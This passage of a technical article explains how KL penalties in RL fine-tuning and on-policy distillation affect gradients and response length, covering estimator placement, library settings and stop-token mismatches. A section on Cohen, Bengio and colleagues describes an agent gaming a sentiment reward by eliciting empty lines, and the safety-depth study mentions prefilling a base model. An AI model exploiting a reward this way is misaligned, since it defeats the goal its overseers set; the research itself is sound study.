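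*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem more generally. It shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's normalised update maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, so a penalty added before the normalisation no longer acts as a simple subtraction. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on about 12,000 mathematics problems, and all three runs with the penalty in the reward collapsed.

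Their alternative computes the advantage from correctness alone, then subtracts β times the sum of log-ratios from the current token to the end. This restores the future part without changing how GRPO ranks the siblings. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 30-billion-parameter model had a 45.2% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts with this method, 22.0% with the penalty in the loss, and 27.5% with no penalty. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty in the loss did better, with 50.9% against 42.2%. Including the future part makes the gradient more faithful to the objective but doesn't reliably raise accuracy.

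Some code averages the penalty over the response's tokens instead of summing it. The two sibling responses then have the same penalty of 0.01 nats, or 0.0005 units of reward at β = 0.05. Averaging in the reward can even favour longer responses, because a policy can lower its penalty by adding text that matches the reference. For example, the 6.9 nats for "Wait" average 0.014 nats per token over 500 tokens and 0.0014 over 5,000.

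### Penalties in the loss

In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO puts k3 in the loss and averages it over each response's tokens. Yao and colleagues prove that this leaves out the future part even when every sample comes from the current policy. The omission is common in distillation too. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) treat the sampled text as fixed when they differentiate, and note that the resulting update is generally not the full gradient of the divergence over responses.

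DeepSeek's argument that PPO may penalise length while GRPO does not is therefore partly right. A summed penalty in the reward can discourage a longer response, but only to the extent that the added text departs from the reference model. GRPO puts an averaged penalty in the loss, where the penalties on later tokens can't discourage a longer response.

GRPO's penalty can still affect length locally, at the points where the policy chooses between stopping and continuing. Suppose that writing "Wait" raises the expected reward by Δ, the text after it matches the reference, and the code uses plain rewards without dividing by length. With the exact penalty, the policy settles at even odds between "Wait" and stopping when Δ is 6.9β. With k3 in the loss, the corresponding value is

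Δ = β · (π − ρ) / (π(1 − π)),

where π and ρ are the two models' probabilities of "Wait". For π = 0.5 and ρ = 0.001, this is about 2β. A smaller benefit is therefore enough to make the policy write "Wait" half the time. Getting it to write "Wait" 99% of the time takes about 100β, compared with 11.5β under the exact penalty.

The strong resistance that the formula predicts near certainty may not appear in a real run. If the policy writes "Wait" 99.9% of the time, nearly all of k3's average gradient comes from the one draw in a thousand in which it stops. That draw has a coefficient (1 − u) of −998, while every other draw has a coefficient of about 1, compared with 6.9 under k2. A batch with no stops therefore provides very little of the predicted resistance.

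Dividing by length also changes each token's weight. A token in the 200-token sibling has a weight of β/200, ten times that of a token in the 2,000-token sibling. The optimiser treats the length as a constant, so the policy isn't rewarded for diluting its penalty with extra tokens, as it would be if the average were in the reward. GRPO divides the reward term by the same length, which keeps the balance between reward and penalty the same at each token but has its own effect on response length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses a similar average and counts the stop token in the length.

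With k1 in the loss, the average gradient is zero only if every token has the same weight. Dividing each response's k1 by that response's own length L makes the average gradient β times the gradient of E[1/L]. Lowering the loss then lowers the average of 1/L, which favours longer responses. In GRPO this has the same effect as subtracting β from every advantage.

k2 in the loss can go either way. Applied token by token, it gives only the local part. Applied to the whole response, as half the square of the summed log-ratio, its derivative is (Σ ℓ)(Σ g), which is the exact gradient with the future part included.

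*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies k2 to whole responses from diffusion models, which refine a complete text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In its Sudoku runs, training was steady with k2, collapsed to zero reward with k1, and stalled at a low reward with k3. k3 contains an exponential, so it can become very large when computed on a whole response. If the reference's log-probability for a response is 20 nats higher than the policy's, k2 is 200 and k3 is about 485 million.

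### What the comparisons found

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with four samples per gradient estimate. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct log-ratio gradient reached similar rewards at the same divergence. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed so close to the reference that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. k1 in the loss had the worst trade-off between reward and divergence at every β, as expected, because this penalty has no effect on average.

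The variants gave different results when the policy started far from its reference. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the only objective. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct local gradient did reduce it, and adding the future part reduced it faster.

Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, five responses per problem and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The advantage was each response's reward minus the average reward of the other four responses to the same problem, with no division by the standard deviation.

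With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen at some values. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β, which fits the wrong sign in the two-token example. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained steadily. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss by the following relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology tests |
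|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These margins can't show how much the future part contributes, because k1 in the reward also minimises a different local divergence than k3 in the loss does. A comparison on Qwen at β = 0.1 is more informative. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the exact gradient, beat using it in the loss alone.

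The success of k1 in the reward seems to conflict with the collapses that Yao and colleagues report. The most likely explanation is that Yao and colleagues divide by the standard deviation and Shah and colleagues do not, although the models and training data also differ.

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using samples from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable at β = 0.005 with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. No variant gives an exact gradient with samples this old. On a code-reasoning task with fresh samples, the same model did best without a penalty.

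Both teams judge the variants by accuracy and divergence, so their results support the gradient calculations but provide little evidence about response length. Shah and colleagues also used a 1,024-token limit in their main runs, which left little room for responses to grow.

### Settings to look for

In verl, a widely used training library, `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward` puts the penalty in the reward, and `actor_rollout_ref.actor.use_kl_loss` puts it in the loss. verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, lists a default loss coefficient of 0.001 and a default estimator of `low_var_kl`, which is k3. The setting `kl_loss_type` also accepts k1 and k2. Adding a plus sign, as in `k3+`, keeps the reported value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. This corrects the direction of the KL divergence at each token but still leaves out the token's effect on the divergence at later tokens.

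Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward. In verl, they are `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. In OpenRLHF, another library, the user sets `kl_estimator` to `k1` and leaves `use_kl_loss` off.

In Hugging Face's TRL library, where the penalty sits depends on the trainer. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes a PPO reward of r − β·KL, while the GRPO trainer puts the penalty in the loss with `beta` as its coefficient. Setting `beta` to 0.0 removes the penalty, as in the *Paper Index* recipe for Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant.

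The size of the penalty also depends on how the code combines tokens, which `loss_type` controls in TRL's GRPO trainer. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module*, which cites verl and OpenRLHF as the code it was modeled on, has separate functions for the two placements, and only the one for the loss takes an aggregation setting, `loss_agg_mode`. The same β can therefore produce penalties of very different sizes in the two positions. For example, a KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats when summed over a 2,000-token response, but stays at 0.01 when averaged.

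### When the measured KL is negative

A single response's k1 sum can be negative even though the true divergence never is. At 0.01 nats per token, the sum over a 200-token response averages 2 nats with a standard deviation of about 2, so roughly one response in six will have a negative sum even when the code is correct. The average over 256 such responses has a standard deviation of 0.125 nats, so if a batch average stays below zero, the sampled tokens probably don't come from the distribution that the code uses to compute their probabilities.

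This fault can reverse the effect of the penalty. Hugging Face warns that a policy gets a positive reward if it makes the measured KL negative, and that doing so can be easier than learning the task. If the log-ratio is negative at a typical token, extra tokens add to the reward.

Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, is one way a KL penalty can end up rewarding extra tokens. Suppose the reference gives those k tokens a total probability of 0.95 and the policy gives them 0.5, with the same relative probabilities among them. If the code computes log-ratios from the full distributions, each sampled token has a log-ratio of about −0.64. At β = 0.05, each token then adds 0.032 to the reward, or 32 per 1,000 tokens.

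A minimum length has a similar effect, because the sampler blocks the stop token until the response reaches that length. The measured KL becomes negative when the policy gives the blocked stop token a higher probability than the reference does. If the policy gives it 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.01, each token sampled in its place has a log-ratio of about −2.3. Over a 50-token minimum, that adds up to −115 nats, or a bonus of 5.7 units at β = 0.05. Hugging Face instead describes the policy as lowering the stop token's probability, which would make the measured KL positive.

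Temperature, which makes sampling more or less random, can also cause the fault. At a very high temperature, the policy in the two-token example would draw "and" and the stop token equally often. The average k1 would then be −0.223 nats, although the true divergence is 0.193 nats.

Code usually adds padding tokens to short responses so that all the responses in a batch have the same length. *Latent Memory Palace* (2026) correctly states that positions after the stop token must have a log-ratio of zero. If the code counts those positions in the penalty, a short response's penalty depends partly on the length of the longest response in the batch.

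The opposite mistake is to drop the real stop token, which can happen when the same token serves as padding and the code masks every copy. For a reference with a constant stopping probability, the divergence is about k − 1 − ln k, where k is the policy's mean length divided by the reference's. The −ln k term comes from the stop token. Without it, the measured KL is about k − 1, which is linear in length. If the policy's mean length is half the reference's, the measured KL is about −0.5 nats, so the faulty code rewards the policy for shortening its responses.

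Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with no top-k or top-p limit and no minimum length. verl's defaults also set the temperature to 1 and turn `ignore_eos` off, so generation ends at the stop token. Logging the batch average of k1 is useful even when training uses another estimate, because a negative average can reveal that samples don't come from the full distribution, while k2 and k3 can't fall below zero.

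### The variants side by side

The answers below assume correct masking and samples from the current policy.

| Where the code puts the penalty | Does a longer response lose more reward? | Do later departures discourage the choice to continue? |
|---|---|---|
| k1 summed in the reward, with return-to-go | Yes, if the added text departs from the reference | Yes |
| k1 sum subtracted from the whole response's reward, then compared with siblings | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, with more noise |
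| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | Yes, but β may not control the strength | Yes, with a distorted weight |
| k1 averaged in the reward | Not necessarily; text that matches the reference lowers the penalty | Only if they raise the average |
| k3 summed in the reward | Yes, if the added text departs from the reference | Yes, but the local part can push the policy away from the reference |
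| k3 in the loss, averaged over the response | No | No |
| k2 in the loss, token by token | No | No |
| k2 in the loss, on the summed log-ratio | Yes, through the gradient | Yes |
| k1 in the loss | No | No |

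## Find where in a long response the cost falls

A KL penalty in the reward can count later departures from the reference model against an earlier choice to continue. How much those departures add to the penalty depends on where in the response they occur.

### Why repeated departures get cheaper

At each token, the penalty compares the policy and the reference model given the same preceding text, which the policy wrote. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue a text in the way it began. Once the policy has written something unusual, the reference model usually gives more of the same a higher probability, so the next similar departure adds less to the penalty. This effect is strongest when the policy repeats the same text.

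Starting five re-checks with "Wait" adds 34.5 nats if the reference model gives the word a probability of 0.001 each time. Suppose instead that the reference model predicts as if the text came from one of two kinds of writer. Ordinary writers re-check with probability 0.001, and one writer in 10,000 always re-checks. Each "Wait" makes it more likely that the text came from a writer who always re-checks.

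| Re-check | Probability of "Wait" under the reference | Nats added | Nats added if the probability stayed at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 6.81 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 2.39 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 6.91 |
| 4 | over 0.999 | 0.00 | 6.91 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.00 | 6.91 |
| Total | | 9.21 | 34.5 |

The total cannot exceed 9.21 nats, even after 1,000 re-checks, because the reference assigns any run of re-checks at least 1/10,000 of the probability that the habitual re-checker would assign it, and −ln(1/10,000) is 9.21.

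### Divergence by token position

Early measurements came from safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base models on 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than later. However, the measurements used harmful answers written by another model, so they don't give the penalty on the safety-trained models' own refusals.

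In another of their experiments, the base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they made its answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even without safety training, the base model usually continued refusing after a few words of refusal. A long refusal can therefore depart from the base model mainly in its opening words.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary instructions. They studied a Llama 3 8B model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. On 1,000 instructions, the model's divergence from the reference was highest at the early tokens and fell over the first 500. Drawing only the first tokens from the DPO model and the rest from the reference gave a better trade-off between reward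 and total KL than blending the two models at every token.

A falling curve can still leave a large total, which stops growing only if the later divergence is close to zero.

Training with verifiable rewards changes few tokens, but they aren't all at the start of a response. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained models' own answers to AIME 2024 problems. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, a GRPO variant with no KL penalty. The next-token distributions were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. A KL penalty therefore can't be the cause of DAPO's sparse changes.

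The average divergence was highest near the beginning, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses had isolated peaks throughout. The team then generated text with the base model and took a token from the trained model only where the two disagreed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8% to SimpleRL's level of about 25%. Matching DAPO's accuracy of about 44% required changing about 280 tokens per response, or 7.8%.

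These percentages don't convert directly into a KL penalty, because the team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that can't exceed 0.69 nats. If a policy always picks a token that the reference gives a one-in-a-million chance, the KL divergence at that point is 13.8 nats, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 0.69. Sparse changes can also add up. If 17% of tokens each added 0.1 nats, a 10,000-token response would total 170 nats, and doubling its length would double the total.

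The pattern is different in models that reason about safety before answering. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and very low divergence on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart is spread over the assessment of the request, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. Yet both models stay far from the original base model for the whole response. The divergence summed over the same text can therefore level off late in the response against one reference model and keep rising against another.

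### Plot the running total

A plot of cumulative KL against token position shows which pattern a training run has. To make one, you can sample a few hundred responses from the policy at temperature 1 and run both models over each one. You then compute the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position and add up the values from the start of the response. Summing the sampled log-ratio instead gives the same curve on average, with more noise.

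Responses of different lengths complicate the average. If the average includes only responses that are still running, the later part of the curve comes from a different and often harder set of prompts. If finished responses keep their final totals, the curve ends at the true divergence per response, but it can flatten just because most responses have ended. Plotting a separate curve for each range of final lengths avoids both problems.

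The slope of the curve multiplied by β is the reward lost per added token, so a steady slope acts like an explicit length penalty. If the curve is flat after token 500, the text beyond that point adds no penalty. If the curve rises in steps, the penalty comes from particular decisions, and a longer response is penalized more only if it contains more of them.

The slope describes text that the policy already writes, so a different way of lengthening the response could have a different price.

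### A bound that does not grow with the number of steps

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that total KL can stay bounded over an agent's lifetime. They are concerned that if the reward is imperfect, a policy that earns almost the maximum may do so in harmful ways. A KL limit should rule such policies out.

In their model, an agent alternates between actions and observations over a fixed number of steps. The reference is a Bayesian predictor given a record of trusted humans acting in the same setting. It averages the predictions of all possible prediction programs, giving a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ and then adjusting the weights by how well each program has predicted the history. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

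Now suppose that an event E happens for the first time. For any target value v below the best achievable, the theorem guarantees a policy that scores above v and whose total KL from that point on has a limit set by

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

K is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. U is the function that scores the agent's history, ξ is the probability the reference gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The number of steps can enter only through the description of U, and a horizon of a million steps takes only about 20 bits to write down.

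The proof builds a copy of every program in the reference's mixture. Each copy makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, then searches for a high-scoring policy and predicts that policy's actions. The extra instructions add at most Δ bits, so each copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.

Before E, each copy and its original make identical predictions, so data on human behaviour cannot change their relative weights. So when E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the mixture predicts the high-scoring policy. The reference therefore gives any sequence of that policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the policy's own probability for it, and the summed log-ratio is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. The theorem as stated divides Δ by log 2, which gives a looser limit in nats. The habitual re-checker's weight of 1/10,000 limited the earlier sum in the same way.

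If Δ were 200 bits, the policy's total KL would be at most 139 nats, whether it acted for 1,000 steps or a million. At β = 0.05, the penalty would reduce the total reward by at most 6.9 units, which a gain of 0.01 per step would offset after about 700 steps.

The agent can copy the reference until E occurs, so it doesn't have to use any of this KL beforehand. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the remaining unprecedented ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

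The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. It also can't be evaluated numerically for a real model, because nobody can compute the description lengths exactly. Cohen and colleagues call Solomonoff induction an unrealistic algorithm and treat it as the limiting case of careful, open-minded prediction. How far the result applies to language models depends on whether they also keep some probability on simple behaviour that never appeared in their training data.

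An alternative proposal is a reference model that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the humans gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from this reference is at least as large as its KL from the humans. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a reference, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

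### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model, which was also the reference model, wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Rewards were undiscounted, and the conversation ended at 256 tokens.

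They first tried a fixed coefficient on the KL penalty but struggled to tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed a policy network that enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained with PPO for 6 million steps, raising the budget gradually from zero over the first half. They ran three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

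With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to write empty lines for the teacher. These led the student to reply with empty lines, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5 each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. Most of the KL came from the first few empty lines. After those, the base model gave a high probability to more empty lines, so each one added little. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all its budget on the same change but produced empty lines less reliably.

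Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents for another 3 million steps on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets. If a departure from the reference model added the same amount of KL anywhere in a conversation, the longer conversations should have had a smaller share of empty lines. The share stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average KL per token had halved. They conclude that practitioners should watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

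The experiment supports the claim that a policy can incur most of its KL when it starts a simple pattern and add little by continuing it. But the agent couldn't choose how long the conversation lasted, so the experiment doesn't show that the KL penalty lets responses grow. Cohen and colleagues add that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so they haven't confirmed the theory's premise that near-optimal policies are simple. Their agent also had a hard KL budget instead of the usual penalty coefficient. With a coefficient of β = 0.05, a KL of 20 nats would subtract 1 unit of reward, as much as two neutral replies earn.

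### Agents that act over many turns

The environment's replies, such as search results and error messages, cancel out of an agent's log-ratio, so training code can omit them. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes the straightforward approach of masking these tokens out of the loss. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) averages the KL term in its loss over the assistant's tokens only. *VAGEN* (2025) puts the penalty in the reward and applies it only to the agent's action tokens.

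The replies can still change the KL penalty on the next action. If a search returns an obviously relevant page and the reference model would open it with probability 0.9, a policy that always opens it adds only 0.11 nats of KL. Twenty such actions add about 2 nats, a penalty of about 0.1 units of reward at β = 0.05.

An action can be plausible under the reference model and still add a lot to the KL penalty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The average negative log-probability of an action under the base model was 12.2 nats for the trained agent's actions and 10.3 for the base model's own, so both were about equally plausible under the base model. Yet the cumulative log-ratio between the trained agent and the base model kept rising during the trained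 agent's successful attempts and reached about 228 nats, compared with 26 on the base model's successful attempts.

The difference arises partly because the KL divergence also depends on how certain the policy is. An action with a negative log-probability of 12.2 nats has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of appearing in exactly that wording. This is normal for a command that the model could write in many ways, but a policy that always chose that wording would add the full 12.2 nats. The cumulative figure also includes the reasoning before each action. A total of 228 nats would reduce the reward by 11.4 at β = 0.05 but by only 0.23 at β = 0.001. For this agent, divergence increased with the number of turns.

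Studies of on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for the student's own outputs, conflict on which turns show the largest gap between student and teacher. In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the highest KL in the early turns of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The last third of turns contributed only about 4% of the total. *ATOD* (2026) also reports the largest gap in the first few turns. In *TCOD*, however, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that KL on ALFWorld rose from turn to turn. In the runs that converged, total KL per attempt started near 1,000 nats and settled near 60.

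Zhou and colleagues attribute low KL in late turns to how strongly the context determines the next token. Suppose the context fixes a share λ of the next-token probability identically in both models, and their distributions over the rest differ by a KL of D nats. The measured KL is then at most (1 − λ)D. With λ = 0.9 and D = 2, it is at most 0.2 nats. This is a problem for distillation because it hides disagreements that the student should learn from. A KL penalty can likewise be small in late turns even when the two models would still make different choices.

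Wang and colleagues instead attribute the rise to accumulating errors, which take the student into situations where the teacher's predictions are unreliable. Both explanations could hold, since a student is easy to predict when stuck in a loop and harder to predict in an unfamiliar situation. Consistent with the first, Zhou and colleagues found lower KL on failed ALFWorld attempts than on successful ones. The two teams also used different students and teachers, and their stated objectives use opposite directions of KL. Both teams use a separate teacher as the reference, and the student may not resemble it at first, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning usually starts out identical to its reference.

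These measurements don't show whether the penalty reduces the number of turns. That would take matched runs with and without it, and the agent-training papers of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to include such a comparison of turn counts. *MUA-RL* (2025) trained tool-using agents with a KL term in the loss. The average number of turns rose early in training and then levelled off at about 21 to 23, while the KL kept increasing. These curves alone can't show whether the KL term stopped the number of turns from rising further.

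Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, come closest to the missing comparison. They trained agents to play Twenty Questions and found that adding a KL term to the loss made no noticeable difference to training, but they report only success rates with and without it. Their reward also gave 2 for a correct guess and subtracted 0.05 per turn, and the number of questions fell during training. A KL penalty in the reward would subtract the same 0.05 if each turn added 1 nat of divergence at β = 0.05, or 50 nats at β = 0.001.

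## Test case: training on the penalty alone

In on-policy distillation, the reward for each token the student writes is the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the student's. This is the KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model. There is no other reward, so a change in response length can't come from a task that favours long answers.

With no task reward, the closed-form optimum is the teacher, so a student that reached it would match the teacher's average output length. The coefficient β doesn't affect this optimum because it multiplies the whole objective. In practice, training has produced some students that output nothing and others that never stop generating.

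### Why a small student stops early

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) credited each token with its return-to-go, the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, so log-ratios late in a response counted against earlier tokens. They found that this sum favoured short responses and led students to output empty ones, probably because a small student can't reproduce the teacher's distribution. Even after the best possible training, some divergence remains at almost every token, so longer responses accumulate more of it.

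The earlier example of a constant stopping probability shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the teacher stops with probability h at every token. The student can choose its own stopping probability, but whenever it continues, its choice among the other tokens diverges from the teacher's by at least d nats. This unavoidable divergence works like an explicit length cost. It multiplies the probability of continuing by exp(−d), so the student's best stopping probability is

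s = 1 − (1 − h) · exp(−d),

which is about h + d when both are small.

| Teacher's mean length | Student's best mean length at d = 0.01 | Student's best mean length at d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

The student's mean response length can't exceed about 1/d tokens, however long the teacher's responses are. The length reading is correct here because the student can't avoid departing from its reference at every token.

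A real teacher rarely stops at the first token, but an empty response can still have the lowest penalty. If the teacher gives the empty response a probability of one in a million, a student that always writes nothing has a divergence of 13.8 nats. A student that writes 100-token answers with an unavoidable divergence of 0.2 nats per token has a total of 20 nats.

Gu and colleagues removed the bias by dividing the sum of later log-ratios by roughly the number of tokens left. They tested this on a GPT-2 student with 125 million parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion. Without the division, the score on validation questions fell from 27.4 to 17.4 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a human-written answer. The comparison gives quality scores, not lengths. However, Gu and colleagues report that when they left out the division or another of their safeguards, the divergence from the teacher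 still fell during training, while the student learned short, repeated or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned high probability. The optimiser was therefore working as intended, because these bad responses lowered the divergence effectively.

A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning usually starts as a copy of its reference model, so d starts at zero. Training then creates some divergence, but the policy could still match the reference exactly, which a small student cannot do.

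### Leaving out later penalties

Recent distillation code often gives each token only its own log-ratio, which leaves out the future part of the gradient. In the example above, this removes nearly all the pressure to stop early. With a teacher that averages 100 tokens and an unavoidable divergence of 0.1 nats per token, the student's mean length settles at about 91 tokens instead of 10. The omission explains why such students don't shorten their responses, but not why they would write far more than the teacher.

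They often do. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained three student-teacher pairs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, after a round of supervised training on worked solutions:

| Student | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |

At first, about half of the smaller student's training responses and about 23% of the larger student's reached the length limit. Accuracy rose, and few responses had repetitive endings, defined as a last 10,000 characters that compress to less than a tenth of their size. Then, within about 30 training steps, the share of responses cut off at the limit rose toward 1 in all three runs, and the share with repetitive endings rose from near zero to between 0.3 and 0.6. Accuracy on a separate set of problems dropped at almost the same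 step.

Repeated tokens made up roughly 30% of all tokens after the collapse, and their average advantage was 4 to 9 times that of other tokens. Luo and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the update favours repetition, so the student repeats itself more and repeated text makes up more of the training data.

The update can favour repetition. Suppose the student has written the same line several times and gives the next repeat a probability of 0.9, while the teacher gives it 0.99. If the student repeats the line, the reward is ln(0.99/0.9), or +0.10. If it writes something else, the reward is ln(0.01/0.1), or −2.30. Training therefore makes the repeat more likely until the student gives it the same probability as the teacher. After that, the divergence is zero and the reward does not favour leaving the loop.

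The loop doesn't earn a positive reward on average in this example. Weighted by how often the student draws each option, the two rewards average −0.14, which is minus the KL divergence at that point. Any complete average over the student's own samples must likewise equal minus the KL divergence, so the measured ratio of 4 to 9 depends on how Luo and colleagues divide tokens into repeated and other. The ratio shows which tokens the update reinforces, but it isn't evidence that a repetitive response has a positive expected reward.

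### Loops as a low-cost continuation

Restoring the later penalties wouldn't necessarily rule out loops, because repeats add almost no divergence once a loop is under way. If starting a loop adds 5 nats, the response could continue to the length limit with a total of about 5. That is less than the 13.8 nats for an empty response and the 20 for a proper 100-token answer in the earlier example, even though the looping response is the longest of the three.

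This would explain why Gu and colleagues saw repeated phrases as well as short outputs, even with return-to-go. Both let the student avoid ordinary text, where it can't match the teacher. To discourage such outputs, they drew each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. Without the mixture, the validation score fell from 27.4 to 22.3.

The feedback loop that Luo and colleagues describe requires a student that trains on its own responses. But Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, also saw length inflation when the teacher wrote the training text. They distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into a base model with 0.6 billion. In runs with up to 4,096 tokens per response, reverse KL made the student's next-token choices almost deterministic and often pushed its test responses toward the length limit. Forward KL, which weights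 tokens by the teacher's probabilities, was steadier. The direction of the KL divergence affected length much more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text.

Zhao and colleagues also computed each token's divergence over the whole vocabulary, so noise from scoring only the sampled token can't be the sole cause of length inflation either. But they paired a base student with a post-trained teacher, and such models can differ in how they end a response.

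### When the models use different stop tokens

A vocabulary can contain several tokens that end a response. A base Qwen3 model usually ends with the end-of-document token, while a post-trained Qwen3 model usually ends with the end-of-chat-turn token. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference alone can make a student model lose its ability to end a response.

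Suppose the student has finished its answer and gives the document token a probability of 0.8. The teacher gives the turn token 0.95 and the document token only 0.001. If the student samples the document token, its reward is ln(0.001/0.8), or −6.7. The update then makes the student less likely to end the response, even though both models put most of their probability on ending it.

The student has almost no chance to learn the other token. Yang and colleagues' main experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base student and a 4-billion-parameter post-trained teacher. Near the end of a response, the student gave the turn token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. Training sampled 12,800 responses of up to 7,168 tokens, or at most about 92 million tokens. Even if the turn token had that probability at every position, the expected number sampled would be less than 0.001. Computing the reverse KL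 over the whole vocabulary wouldn't help much, because its gradient also weights each token by the student's probability for it.

During training, the student's probability of producing its own stop token at the end of each response fell from about 0.8 to near zero. Responses grew until many hit the length limit. In one example, the student reached the correct answer to a competition problem after 1,094 tokens, then wrote another 7,098, including the same "Final Answer" block 704 times.

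Yang and colleagues tried four fixes:

| Fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Let either token end a response, without changing the reward | Length grew almost as before |
| Move the teacher's probability for all stop tokens onto the student's preferred one | Length stayed much closer to the teacher's |
| Add up the stop tokens in both models and treat them as a single action | Length stayed much closer to the teacher's |
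| Move the teacher's probability as above, and also block the student from drawing any other stop token | Length stayed much closer to the teacher's |

The first fix fails because the student almost never draws the turn token, and the document token still receives its negative reward. The other three change that reward. If the code adds up the stop tokens' probabilities in the example above, the total is 0.951 for the teacher and 0.8 for the student, so the reward for stopping is +0.17 instead of −6.7.

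Treating all stop tokens as a single action also reduced length inflation with Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, although the Llama student's responses stayed much longer than the teacher's. The two Gemma models list the same stop tokens in their configuration files but prefer different ones, so comparing those files isn't enough to find a mismatch. A reliable way to check is to compare the probabilities that the two models give to each stop token at the end of some finished responses.

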